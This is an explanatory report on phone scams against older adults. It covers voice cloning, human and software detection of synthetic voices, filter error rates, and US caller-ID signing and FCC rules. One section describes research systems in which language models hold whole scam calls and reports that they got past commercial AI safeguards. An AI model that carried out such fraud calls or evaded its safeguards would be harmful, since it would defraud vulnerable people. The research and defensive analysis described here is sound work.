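# AI call screening and scam interception for vulnerable people, and how attackers adapt

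## How phone scams work and where a call can be stopped

A phone scam is a fraud in which the caller persuades whoever answers to hand over money, personal information or control of a device. Police and security researchers also call this voice phishing, or vishing. Some scammers start with a robocall, in which an autodialler plays a recorded or synthetic voice, and put a human on the line only when somebody responds. Others ring their targets one at a time.

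Phone makers and phone companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to counter scam calls. Call screening software answers an unknown caller and asks who is calling and why before the phone's owner decides whether to pick up. In-call scam detection software analyses the call during the conversation and warns the user if it resembles a scam. Older adults report larger losses than any other age group, so they have the most money at stake if these tools fail.

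### From the list to the payment

A scam call starts with a phone number, which is easy to get. Scammers get numbers from data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), data breaches and public profiles, according to Google's *What comes next in the fight against unwanted phone calls* (2025), a white paper that also promotes Google's scam detector. With only a list of numbers, they can use the same script on everyone, such as one about a suspicious Amazon order. If they also know who is old, they can use a script about Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65. If they know the names of relatives, they can pose as a specific grandchild, sometimes with voice cloning (synthetic speech that imitates a real person's voice). Nothing on the victim's phone can prevent this preparation.

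The scammer then places the call. Internet calling is cheap, and so is the software for caller ID spoofing, which makes a call display a number other than the one it comes from. Google dates the heavy use of spoofed local numbers to the 2010s, when people had begun to ignore toll-free numbers and unfamiliar area codes. The phone network is the first place the call can be stopped. Phone companies in the United States and Canada digitally sign many calls to vouch for the calling number, and they can block or label calls that look wrong. But nobody has spoken at this point, so a phone company can judge the call only by its number, route and calling pattern.

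A call can next be stopped at the handset, before it rings or before the owner picks up. A warning label may persuade the owner not to answer, or screening software may take the call first. Screening adds one piece of evidence, the caller's own account of who they are, which Google concedes its software cannot verify. In a 2023 Google survey of 551 US adults, 42% said they had answered a call and spoken to a scammer in the past year.

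Once the person answers, the scammer usually opens with something alarming or enticing, claims to be someone the victim would trust, and then makes a request. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes a call with all three parts. Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida, heard a clone of her daughter's voice, crying about a car accident and legal trouble and pleading for bail money. Brightwell gave more than $15,000 in cash to a courier who came to her home. She discovered the scam when she spoke to her real daughter.

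Software that analyses the call has its best evidence at this stage, because the caller has to ask for something, but it also has the least time to act. A scammer who is still on the line can coach the victim, which means guiding them live through payments, settings changes or answers to a bank's questions, and can explain away a warning as it appears. The victim may also have suspected nothing before the warning. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people whom it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being deceived, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Those frauds run for weeks or months and mostly start online, so the share could be quite different for a one-hour phone call.

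The payment is the last chance to stop a scam before the victim loses money. Scammers ask for wire transfers, gift cards, cryptocurrency or cash because victims can rarely recover them. A bank can delay a transfer, and a teller or shop cashier can ask what the money is for. Google cites a 2019 survey by the FINRA Foundation, a US investor-education body, in which 51% of victims who had experienced such an intervention avoided losing money. However, the survey relied on victims' memories, and the people who stepped in were tellers, cashiers and other trained employees, so it gives little reason to expect the same result from a text warning on a phone.

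A courier took Brightwell's cash from the house, so no bank could put a hold on it. In 2025, the FBI received roughly 725 complaints about couriers who collect cash or gold. Losses totaled $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000 per complaint.

A victim who reports quickly still has a chance to recover the money, because the FBI can ask banks to freeze funds that have already moved. It did so in 3,900 cases in 2025, and banks froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. Only 642 of those cases involved victims aged 60 or over. The losses in those 642 cases came to $65 million, less than 1% of what that age group reported losing, and banks froze about half of it.

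### Who is vulnerable

A person is vulnerable to phone scams if their circumstances make scam calls more likely to reach them, more likely to succeed, or more costly when they succeed. Age has its greatest effect on the cost. Baby Boomers, now roughly 62 to 80, hold about 51% of US wealth, so Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, finds their large individual losses unsurprising. Retired people also have little chance to earn the money back.

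Cognitive impairment more directly affects whether a scam call succeeds. Someone with dementia may forget what the caller said five minutes ago or what their son advised last week, and an on-screen alert helps only if they can read it, believe it and act on it. The Senate Aging Committee notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, advises people to talk to someone they trust before they pay, but an isolated person may have no one to call. Hearing loss makes a voice harder to judge and a spoken warning easier to miss. These points are inferences from how calls work. The FBI's complaint tables cover age, state and type of crime, but not dementia, living alone or hearing loss.

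Some people who lose money to a scam are later targeted by a recovery scam, in which someone poses as an official, a lawyer or a recovery firm and offers to get the money back. The FBI counted 10,516 such complaints among its cryptocurrency cases in 2025. People aged 60 and over filed 2,529 of them and reported losses of $540 million, though that sum may include money lost in the original scam.

There is strong evidence that older adults lose more per scam, a claim often confused with the separate claim that scammers target them more. Dividing the losses reported to the FBI by the number of complaints gives about $5,000 per complaint for people in their twenties, $17,700 for people in their forties and $38,500 for people aged 60 and over. Losses also rise with age within the older group. In 2023, the median reported loss was $804 for people in their seventies and $1,450 for those aged 80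 and over, according to the FTC. Among older adults, scams that began with a phone call had a median loss of $2,210, compared with $650 for those that began on social media, according to the Fox Business article *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*.

It is harder to tell whether scammers target older people more often, because complaints show what people chose to report, not how often scammers called them. Some scripts are plainly aimed at older people, and in the 2024 data the FTC found that older adults were much more likely than younger adults to report losing money to tech support, prize, romance and government impersonation scams. Yet across all fraud, older adults reported losing money at a lower rate than younger ones. The FTC suggests that they may be better at avoiding a loss, or more willing to report a scam that failed. In 2025 people aged 60 and over filed 469,597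 fraud reports, of which only about 123,000 mentioned a loss (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

### What the loss figures count

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI in 2025, 37% more than the year before, and reported losing $7.748 billion, a rise of 59%. Across all ages, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over accounted for 3,143 of those complaints and $352 million of those losses.

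These FBI totals cover internet crime of every kind, though press coverage often presents them as figures for phone scams or cloned voices. Investment fraud alone makes up $3.5 billion of the older group's losses, and scammers typically start the cryptocurrency version of it through texts, social media, advertisements or dating apps. A few complaints concern business losses that an older employee reported. The FBI category closest to phone scams is call center fraud, which covers tech support and government impersonation scams and cost people aged 60 and over about $1.45 billion. For calls specifically, Google cites FTC data showing more than 200,000 complaints and $695 million in losses across all ages in the first three quarters of 2024.

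The totals also depend on who reports, and to whom. For the same age group in the same year, the FTC's database records about $3 billion in losses, less than half the FBI's total. The FTC estimates the true cost at $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, as Rijo reports. Only about 46% of the fraud reports in the FTC's database give the person's age. With this much missing, nobody can tell how much of a yearly rise comes from more fraud rather than more reporting.

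The AI figure is also unreliable because the FBI applies the label when a complaint mentions AI. The count therefore leaves out victims who never realised a voice was synthetic and includes those who wrongly guessed that one was. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. In its discussion of AI, the FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, the kind that caught Brightwell, at just over $5 million. That is probably far too low, but it is the report's closest figure for scams that clone a relative's voice.

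A small number of very large losses make up most of the money in all these sums. In the FTC's 2025 data, 6% of older victims lost $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70% of the money lost by this group, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). A filter could therefore stop most scam calls and barely reduce the total if it missed the calls that lead to the largest losses.

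### Counting a filter's mistakes

Any system that sorts calls makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate call that the system treats as a scam or keeps from the person. A false negative is a scam call that it lets through without a warning. The table gives invented results for a detector that handles 10,000 calls.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam calls | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
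| Legitimate calls | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all calls that are scams before any filter is applied, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of scam calls that the system catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two of every three warnings are wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only 2% of legitimate calls, because legitimate calls outnumber scams 99 to 1. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this detector scores 98%, while one that never warned anybody would score 99%.

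Precision therefore depends on where in the chain the detector sits. If the phone network starts blocking 80 of the 100 scam calls before they reach the handset, the same detector, with the same recall, catches 18 of the remaining 20 and still raises 198 false alarms. Its precision drops to about 8%, which gives the user more reason to ignore its warnings even though the user is safer.

If 8,000 of the legitimate calls come from saved contacts and the detector skips those calls, it produces only 38 false alarms and its precision rises to 70%. But it will also miss any scammer whose call displays a saved contact's number.

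## The cloned voice of a relative in trouble

A scammer can imitate both a relative's voice and their phone number. On May 14, 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a number with no name attached. A man told her he had her daughter, asked whether the daughter had panic attacks, and put on a voice that was crying and apologising to "Mom". "IT WAS HER VOICE," Del Mastro wrote in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her testimony for a Senate Aging Committee hearing that July.

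The man demanded $20,000 and threatened the whole family. He kept Del Mastro on the line for five and a half hours, sent her from shop to shop to wire money to Mexico, and told her to stay silent in the shops while he listened. She sent $2,500. Her husband, who joined her partway through, sent another $2,900. About four hours in, she heard the voice again, with a sad "sorry" and "I love you." The man then promised to release the daughter outside a Walmart. When Del Mastro could not find her there, she reached her by phone at work.

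The claim that the voice was cloned is an inference. Del Mastro's written testimony never mentions AI. An early local report, Quigley's *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (2026), presents the cloning as fact, but supports it only with an anti-scam advocate's explanation that scammers can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. Two days later, Leib (2026), in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, was more careful and noted that police were still investigating. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* also lists the cloning as reported, not confirmed. By the time of the hearing, the news agency IANS (2026), in *AI Scams Threaten Seniors*, stated without qualification that scammers had cloned the daughter's voice.

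Del Mastro's identification of the voice is some evidence, since a mother knows her daughter's voice and she recognized it twice, hours apart. But each time she was terrified and heard only a few words, which any frightened daughter might say and a woman acting the part could also have said. None of these accounts mentions a recording of the call, and without a recording or an arrest the question is hard to settle.

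Whether the voice was cloned or an actor's affects which defence could have helped. A synthetic-speech detector would have had two short passages to analyse, and nothing to detect if the voice was an actor's. Software that follows the conversation would have had hours of threats and payment instructions to analyse.

### How a clone is made

A voice-cloning system typically uses three neural networks in sequence, according to the Senate Aging Committee. The speaker encoder extracts the distinctive features of a person's voice, such as tone and accent, from a recording. The speech synthesis network combines these features with a written text and predicts how that person would say it. The vocoder turns the result into sound.

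*Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a recent system of this kind in more detail. The system's speaker encoder turns a recording of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers. The synthesis network uses that list and the text to predict a sequence of tokens, which are codes for successive pieces of speech. The system converts the tokens into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and the vocoder computes the sound wave from the chart. The system doesn't need a transcript of the recording, and the clone can speak a language that the person doesn't speak in it.

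Engineers call this zero-shot cloning because the system can copy a voice that wasn't in its training data. It has already learned from other speakers how speech works in general, so it needs only a short recording to capture what is particular to one person. The Senate Aging Committee puts the minimum at a few seconds of publicly available audio. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recorded answers each.

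Voice conversion, a related technique, starts from a person's speech instead of text, and changes the voice while keeping the words and timing. According to *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), it too needs only a short sample of the voice being copied. A scammer could therefore act out the distress and use the software to sound like the relative.

Companies that sell voice cloning could do more to check for consent. The US group Consumer Reports found that most of the leading products it examined had no strong technical barrier to cloning someone without permission, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Stricter checks would not affect people who run cloning software on their own computers.

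### Whether people can hear the difference

In a family emergency call, the listener has to judge whether the voice belongs to a particular person. Barrington and colleagues tested this by playing pairs of clips to 304 listeners without telling them that some voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of the same speaker, the typical listener got every pair right. When one clip was a clone of the other speaker, listeners judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener answered "same" for only 11% of pairs from different people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

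Those speakers were strangers to the listeners, whereas Del Mastro had known her daughter's voice for 37 years. But familiarity may help less than one would hope. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment with a voice clone of a university professor whom the participants knew. They identified the clone correctly in only 37% of cases. The result may not carry over to the more familiar voices of close family.

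People do somewhat better than chance when researchers ask them directly whether a voice is real. In a second test by Barrington and colleagues, 300 listeners identified 60.8% of the clones and correctly accepted 67.4% of the real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech generators. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are among the easiest generators to obtain.

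More surprisingly, players recognised only 64.1% of genuine clips in 2026, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust recorded speech in general, though some of the drop could come from the later game's use of newer collections of real speech. Whatever the cause, players in the later game mistook more than a third of the genuine voices for fakes, so a grandson who really is calling from a police station may not be believed.

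AI voices do not seem to be easier to recognise when they read scam scripts. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the openings of four scam calls, about bank fraud, taxes, a lottery and a prize. Two men and two AI voices delivered them, calmly and urgently, in 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two people in the United States labelled each clip as human, AI or unsure, and were right 37.5% of the time on average. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Participants often cited pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the AI clips had all of these too. The nine participants who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes scored about 40%.

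Bhatti and colleagues overstate this result when they call it below chance, because they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, and someone picking at random among three answers would score 33%. Their better evidence is a separate measure of how well listeners told the two kinds of voice apart, which was about zero. The study was small, with 22 people and four speakers. It also used generic AI voices from a commercial service, so the result applies more to a fake bank official than to a fake daughter.

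Only five of those 22 participants were 60 or over. The best evidence on age comes from *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025), in which 58 younger adults (22 to 38) and 60 middle-aged and older adults (54 to 79) listened to sentences spoken by ten people and ten Google synthetic voices. The older group more often mistook the synthetic voices for human, but the two groups judged the human voices about equally well. A second experiment with 161 new participants found the same weakness. The average older listener did worse than about five in six of the younger ones.

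Herrmann and Cui suspected that high-frequency hearing loss explained the age gap, so they removed all sound above 4 kHz for about half of the listeners in the first experiment. The gap remained. The ability to recognise emotions from tone of voice did predict success. Older listeners were weaker at this, but age still mattered after the researchers accounted for it.

Other studies disagree about age, but they had few older listeners. Müller and Choong saw no trend, but their age analysis stops at 49. Barrington and colleagues also found no effect among listeners aged 18 to 77, whose average age was 35. An earlier game-based study found older players more susceptible, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). On balance, older people are probably worse at recognizing AI-generated voices. But Herrmann and Cui's numbers can't be applied directly to the most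 vulnerable people, because their study excluded anyone who uses hearing aids or has a history of neurological disease.

Hearing loss may matter less than its severity. Pasternak and colleagues showed video clips to 80 people in person, some with only the sound faked. Hard-of-hearing participants caught 90.0% of the fake soundtracks and hearing participants 90.3%. People with cochlear implants caught 79.4%, and d/Deaf participants without implants 41.2%. Everyone could see the speaker's face, so the scores are weak evidence of how any of the groups would do on the phone.

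All these listeners had an easier task than Del Mastro. Most knew that they might hear a fake, players of Müller and Choong's game could replay a clip as often as they liked, and nobody was threatening the listeners' children. So people should check the caller's identity in a way that does not depend on the voice, such as calling the relative back, asking for a family password, or using Android's check that a call comes from the contact's own phone.

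### Whether software can hear it

Software does better than people, at least on clean recordings. Müller and Choong ran their own detector on the clips from their game, and it was right 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer kinds of generator. One, the most common kind among freely available models, builds speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds text. The other, diffusion, starts from random noise and refines it into speech.

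These figures do not measure how well the detector works on speech from a generator that was absent from its training data. Müller and Choong trained it partly on public data and took the test clips from public collections, so the training data may include speech from some of the generators used in the test. They acknowledge that detectors generally do poorly on unfamiliar generators. Pasternak and colleagues add that accuracy also drops when someone processes the generated audio or adapts it to avoid detection.

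Phone networks compress the sound of every call, and an ordinary call without high-definition audio carries almost nothing above 4 kHz. Herrmann and Cui note that synthetic speech tends to have less detail than human speech at high frequencies, so an ordinary call removes one clue that a voice is fake. Müller and Choong did not put their clips through a phone network, so their 94.5% is best read as an upper limit on how well the same detector would work on a call.

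Another difficulty is that most detection techniques work on finished recordings rather than live calls, as Barrington and colleagues point out, though South Korean carriers already offer synthetic-voice alerts.

Even a detector with 94.5% accuracy would perform poorly on a phone that checked every call. Suppose it were that accurate on both real and synthetic voices, and one call in a hundred used a synthetic voice. Out of 10,000 calls, it would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 545, so only about 15% of the flagged calls would use a synthetic voice.

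Some alerts that correctly detect a synthetic voice would still involve honest callers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people who have lost the ability to speak can use synthetic voices, sometimes clones of their own. A scammer who speaks in their own voice would set off no alert. A synthetic voice is a reason to look harder at a call, but the request for money is much better evidence of fraud.

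### AI systems that hold the whole conversation

In the cases so far, people ran the scam and at most used AI for a voice. Bhatti and colleagues describe two systems, built by researchers, in which a language model generates the words and speech software voices them. In controlled experiments, ViKing, by Figueiredo and colleagues, placed calls and got people to reveal sensitive information at what Bhatti and colleagues call substantial rates. ScamAgent, by Badhe, retains information across a long conversation and breaks a fraudulent goal into smaller tasks. Research of this kind has also shown that scam systems can get past the safeguards in commercial AI models.

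The studies mainly measured whether an attack succeeded, whether safeguards held and how much the attack cost. ViKing succeeded if it extracted information, which is a real harm because account details can be enough to steal money. But that is very different from keeping a terrified couple obedient for five hours and through four payments, which researchers could hardly test ethically.

The Senate Aging Committee cites a clearer figure for email, from research on personalised phishing messages that AI wrote and sent without human help. Recipients clicked on 54% of them, the same rate as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing. Clicking takes a second and seems harmless, so this is weak evidence about whether AI can persuade someone to hand over their savings.

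The stronger reason to worry about automated callers is that they could cut scammers' labour costs. At least two men took part in the call to Del Mastro, which lasted most of a working day and brought in $5,400. If software could do even the first ten minutes of that work, a gang could try far more families and save its people for those who believed the story. Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association made a similar point at the Senate hearing, where he said AI was "industrialising" traditional scams, IANS reported.

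### How often the voice really is a clone

Investigators can sometimes prove that a voice was cloned. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a political consultant had paid a man $150 to make the audio with a commercial cloning service. With so many recipients, copies of the call were easy to find, and investigators traced the audio to the man who made it. A family emergency call goes to one person and usually leaves no recording.

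Most family cases therefore rest on the victim's impression. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), a former Homeland Security official describes the earliest case he knows of. In February 2020, a Pennsylvania lawyer nearly wired $9,000 in bail money after a call in what he came to believe was a clone of his son's voice. He stopped when his real son phoned. Sharon Brightwell gave $15,000 to a courier after hearing a voice that the Senate Aging Committee calls an AI clone, but the committee does not explain how anyone established that.

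Surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. Ferraro cites one from late 2024 by Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls, which estimated that 26% of UK residents had received a call with a cloned voice in the previous 12 months. Of those, 35% said they had lost money. Together, these figures would mean that about one UK resident in eleven lost money to a cloned voice within a year, which is very hard to believe. It is much more likely that people guessed wrong about what they had heard, given how many of Müller and Choong's players took real voices for fakes.

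The FBI's figure of just over $5 million for AI distress scams in 2025 is far lower, but it is also based on victims' impressions. The true figure could be anywhere in a wide range. Cloning is cheap and it works, so scammers have good reason to use it. It would be strange if none of these family cases involved a cloned voice, but this reasoning doesn't show how many did.

Scammers also need cloning less than the headlines imply. They were posing as arrested grandchildren, in what police call the grandparent scam, long before anyone could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. The older version works because a crying voice on a bad line is hard to identify, and a frightened grandparent assumes it is their grandchild's. Someone else, such as a supposed lawyer, can then take over before the listener has much time to doubt the voice. The Pennsylvania call included a supposed lawyer, and in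 Del Mastro's call a kidnapper did nearly all the talking.

Cloning presumably makes the opening of the call more convincing, especially to people who would have noticed the wrong voice. To measure its effect, researchers would need success rates for the same story with and without a clone, and complaint data cannot provide them.

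## Caller ID checks and spam labels in United States phone networks

Before a call rings, US carriers can use digital signatures to check whether the caller has a right to use the number on the screen, and statistics to check whether that number's recent calls resemble a scammer's.

### How phone companies sign a call

The signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, is named after two sets of technical standards. Congress ordered its adoption in 2019, and phone companies have been deploying it for roughly five years (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, describes how the system works in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a proposal to tighten it.

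A phone company first needs a digital certificate. To get one, it files revenue data with the FCC, obtains a company code and registers in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where it describes how it keeps illegal calls off its network. An administrator then issues it a token, which it exchanges for the certificate at one of 11 approved certification authorities. Certificates expire, so the company must periodically present its token again.

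When a customer places a call, the originating company (the one that puts the call onto the network) creates a digital record containing its own name, the calling number and a grade of A, B or C. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of a matching public key. Other companies may carry the call part of the way. The terminating company, which serves the recipient, uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the call and that nobody has altered the record since. The terminating company can then show a checkmark on the recipient's phone or pass the grade to its spam filter.

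The grade, or attestation level, indicates how much the originating company knows about the caller's right to the number. A company that gives an A asserts that it put the call onto the network, can identify its customer and has verified that the customer is entitled to the number. A company that gives a B asserts only the first two. A C usually means that the company has no relationship with the caller, as when a gateway company passes on a call from abroad. Calls with a B or C often come from honest people. Displaying a different number can also be legitimate, as when a clinic calls from a back-office line and shows its main number.

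Even a correct A-level attestation doesn't show why the customer is calling. If a scammer opens an account and the phone company assigns a number to it, the scammer is entitled to use that number and the calls can earn an A. The consumer group NCLC (2026) made this point in comments to the FCC and added that callers can rent numbers temporarily. A checkmark might lead people to believe the system does more than the industry body that governs it claims. According to STI-GA's *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026), the signature's purpose is to identify the originating company so that investigators can trace an illegal call to whoever put it on the network.

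### Missing signatures and wrong grades

Many calls arrive with no signature. Signatures travel only over networks that use internet technology, so one older link on the route can remove them. TNS (2026), a company that sells call-analysis software, found that 85% of traffic between seven large US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. The share for large carriers was also 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024), so most of the room for improvement is outside this group. TNS has an interest in this finding because it sells small carriers a service for replacing their old networks.

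Another vendor, TransNexus, measures calls as they arrive at the hundreds of phone companies that use its products. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company has recorded. The share was 38.0% eleven months earlier, in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The August shares for grades A, B and C add up to only 47.5%, which leaves an unexplained gap of 7.3 percentage points.

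The best recent figures on robocalls with signatures come from the same August data. Robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. The grade is useful evidence, since a C call was about five times as likely as an A call to be a robocall. But because A is by far the most common grade, A calls still accounted for roughly two in five of the robocalls whose grade can be worked out from these figures. The figures are a poor guide to how often a cloned-voice call carries an A, because some robocalls are lawful, such as a school's closure notice, and a scam call dialed by hand wouldn't count as a robocall.

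TransNexus ranked phone companies by the share of their signed calls that were robocalls. The ten with the highest shares gave the top grade, A, to 71% of the calls they signed in August. That is an improvement on the 89.4% TransNexus reported for September 2025, though the companies in the worst ten can change from month to month.

Calls from invalid numbers provide better evidence of wrong grades. No customer can be entitled to an invalid number, so every A given to such a call is wrong. According to TNS data cited by the FCC, some large carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls in the first half of 2025, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57%.

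Banks have a similar complaint. A consultant for the American Bankers Association identified 12,900 calls in 2025 that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large companies, including banks. In joint comments with other financial trade groups, the American Bankers Association (2026) reports that 80.2% of these calls had an A or a B. Combining the two grades makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A phone company that gives a B hasn't vouched for the number, so a B on a spoofed call may be accurate. The share with an A would be more informative.

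Lingo Telecom wrongly gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, which displayed a spoofed number. It had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used. The technical standard lets each phone company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number, which leaves room for such mistakes. Honest companies can also struggle, because a business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no direct way to check them. When service is resold, the originating company may know only the reseller and not the caller.

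### How carriers label and block calls

Carriers must block some calls and may block others. Blocking is easiest to justify when nobody could properly be calling from the number, such as when no phone company has assigned it. Carriers must also make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centers.

For most other calls, carriers rely on analytics software that builds a history for each number. A number that suddenly places thousands of calls, most of them lasting a few seconds, looks like an autodialler. Complaints from recipients increase suspicion, and a signature's grade can raise or lower it. TNS analyses more than 1.5 billion call events a day from over 500 phone companies, so its software can spot a calling campaign spread too thinly for any one company to notice.

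The three largest mobile carriers offer this protection under their own brands: ActiveArmor at AT&T, Call Filter at Verizon and Scam Shield at T-Mobile. All three show a warning on the incoming-call screen for suspected spam and can block calls they rate as especially risky. Blocking can protect someone with dementia, who may answer despite a warning. But it also does more harm than a warning when the software is wrong, and businesses complain that carriers wrongly label or block their calls.

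Google has published figures from the phone app on its Pixel handsets showing how people respond to these signals. People answered calls from unknown numbers 20% more often when the app showed them as verified, and 34% less often when it labelled them as spam. Google doesn't explain how it made the comparison, or whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Verified callers may also differ from unverified ones in other ways, such as calling at more convenient times. Google was also promoting its own phones, so the figures are best taken as a sign that people notice the labels.

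If the 34% is a relative drop, people still answered about two thirds of the labelled calls that they would otherwise have answered. The 20% rise helps any scammer who obtains an A, because the checkmark makes the call more likely to succeed. Neither number measures how often the labels were right. That would require knowing which calls were scams, and a carrier rarely learns what the caller asked for.

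### How callers adapted

A spam label depends on a number's history, so scammers change numbers. According to Google, they often do this before a number has collected enough complaints to trigger a warning. Reports are also subjective, since one person may report a call that another would want, such as a car dealer returning a call.

Scammers still use local-looking numbers despite call signatures. They once had to spoof these numbers but can now rent real ones, which makes their calls easier to sign with an A. In March 2026, the FCC proposed limits on the resale and rapid turnover of numbers in a separate proceeding. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents competitors to the big carriers, replied that such limits would disrupt legitimate wholesale business and raise costs without reducing illegal robocalls. Its members have a commercial stake in that trade, but the worry is reasonable because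 honest businesses use the same wholesale market.

Scammers also look for phone companies that ask few questions. Evidence cited by the FCC shows that 90% of the problem calls analysed by the company ZipDX came from 45 carriers. Nearly 11,000 companies were registered in the Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2026. Phone companies earn money from the traffic they carry, so they have a reason to keep a bad customer. Consumer advocates told the FCC that investigators had repeatedly traced scam robocalls to one carrier, SK Teleco, and informed the companies further along the route, but those companies kept accepting its calls.

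A SIM box is a device that holds many SIM cards and turns calls arriving over the internet into ordinary mobile calls. It exploits the trust that a mobile carrier places in its own subscribers. A call from abroad would normally enter through a gateway company and get a C grade. Through a SIM box, it appears to start on a US carrier's network, from one of that carrier's own numbers, and can get an A grade. TNS names this as one reason to trust A grades less, but its announcement of the findings includes no estimate of how many scam calls arrive this way.

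The cloned-voice calls described earlier need few of these tricks. The hours-long call to Deborah Del Mastro would look more like a family conversation than a robocall campaign to analytics software, and a number used for one such call has little or no bad history. A spam label would also be unlikely if the scammer displayed a relative's real number, though Android's check that a call comes from the contact's own phone is meant to catch this. Network analytics work best against callers who dial thousands of people, so they may miss the few calls that lead to the largest losses.

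### The FCC's 2026 proposal

The FCC adopted its proposal on May 20, 2026, and released it the next day. Much of it concerns "upstream" providers, the companies from which a phone company accepts calls. The current rule requires a phone company to take reasonable steps to keep an upstream provider from sending a high volume of illegal traffic, while the proposed rule would require effective measures against any illegal calls. Before signing or renewing a contract, a phone company would have to collect and verify information about the upstream provider's owners, premises, finances and regulatory record. It would also have to monitor the provider's traffic after that and respond to signs of trouble.

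The proposal would also make an A grade harder to justify. The originating company would need to have assigned the number itself or received a certificate from the company that did, though the FCC asks whether to allow other proof. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would no longer be enough. The rules would prohibit phone companies from giving grades that are deliberately too high or too low, and from selling better ones. Resellers would have to grade their own customers' calls, since they are more likely to know who is calling.

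Phone companies would also have to block unsigned internet calls at every point along the route, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. At present, a company can leave a call unsigned and another company may still deliver it.

Finally, the FCC wants to require STI-GA to vet companies before they receive tokens for the signing system, investigate evidence of misuse and permanently remove companies that break the rules. STI-GA told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked tokens only from companies that failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. It has also revoked tokens after the FCC took action against a company, and says that other companies corrected their mistakes.

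STI-GA objects that it was never meant to be an enforcement agency and that the FCC has no legal authority to make it one. Its board consists largely of representatives of phone companies, including AT&T and Comcast, who could end up deciding whether to shut out their own competitors. STI-GA also points out that a company must appear in the Robocall Mitigation Database to get a token, but the FCC accepts every filing and removes bad companies only afterwards. It asks the FCC to fix this first and to delay the changes to STI-GA's role.

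The Voice on the Net Coalition (2026), which represents internet-calling companies and has a seat on STI-GA's board, thinks the proposal is disproportionate. It argues that if 45 companies cause 90% of the trouble, the FCC should investigate those 45 and remove the guilty ones from the database, which would make it illegal for other companies to carry their calls. The coalition supports writing the A, B and C standards into the FCC's rules, but opposes mandatory blocking of unsigned calls while older networks remain in use. A lawful call can lose its signature on an older link, and the recipient's phone company may be unable to tell it from one that was never signed.

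The objection to blocking is strong because little of the traffic between small carriers is signed. The FCC proposed in 2025 to require caller ID checks on the old networks too, but trade groups replied that this could divert money from replacing them, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). The coalition's argument about the 45 companies is less persuasive. Removing a company does little if its owners can return under another name, so the FCC wants phone companies to find out who owns an upstream provider before accepting its calls. But paperwork won't stop a phone company that is willing to ignore abuse. The American Bankers Association supports the proposal and urges the FCC to fund enough staff to enforce it.

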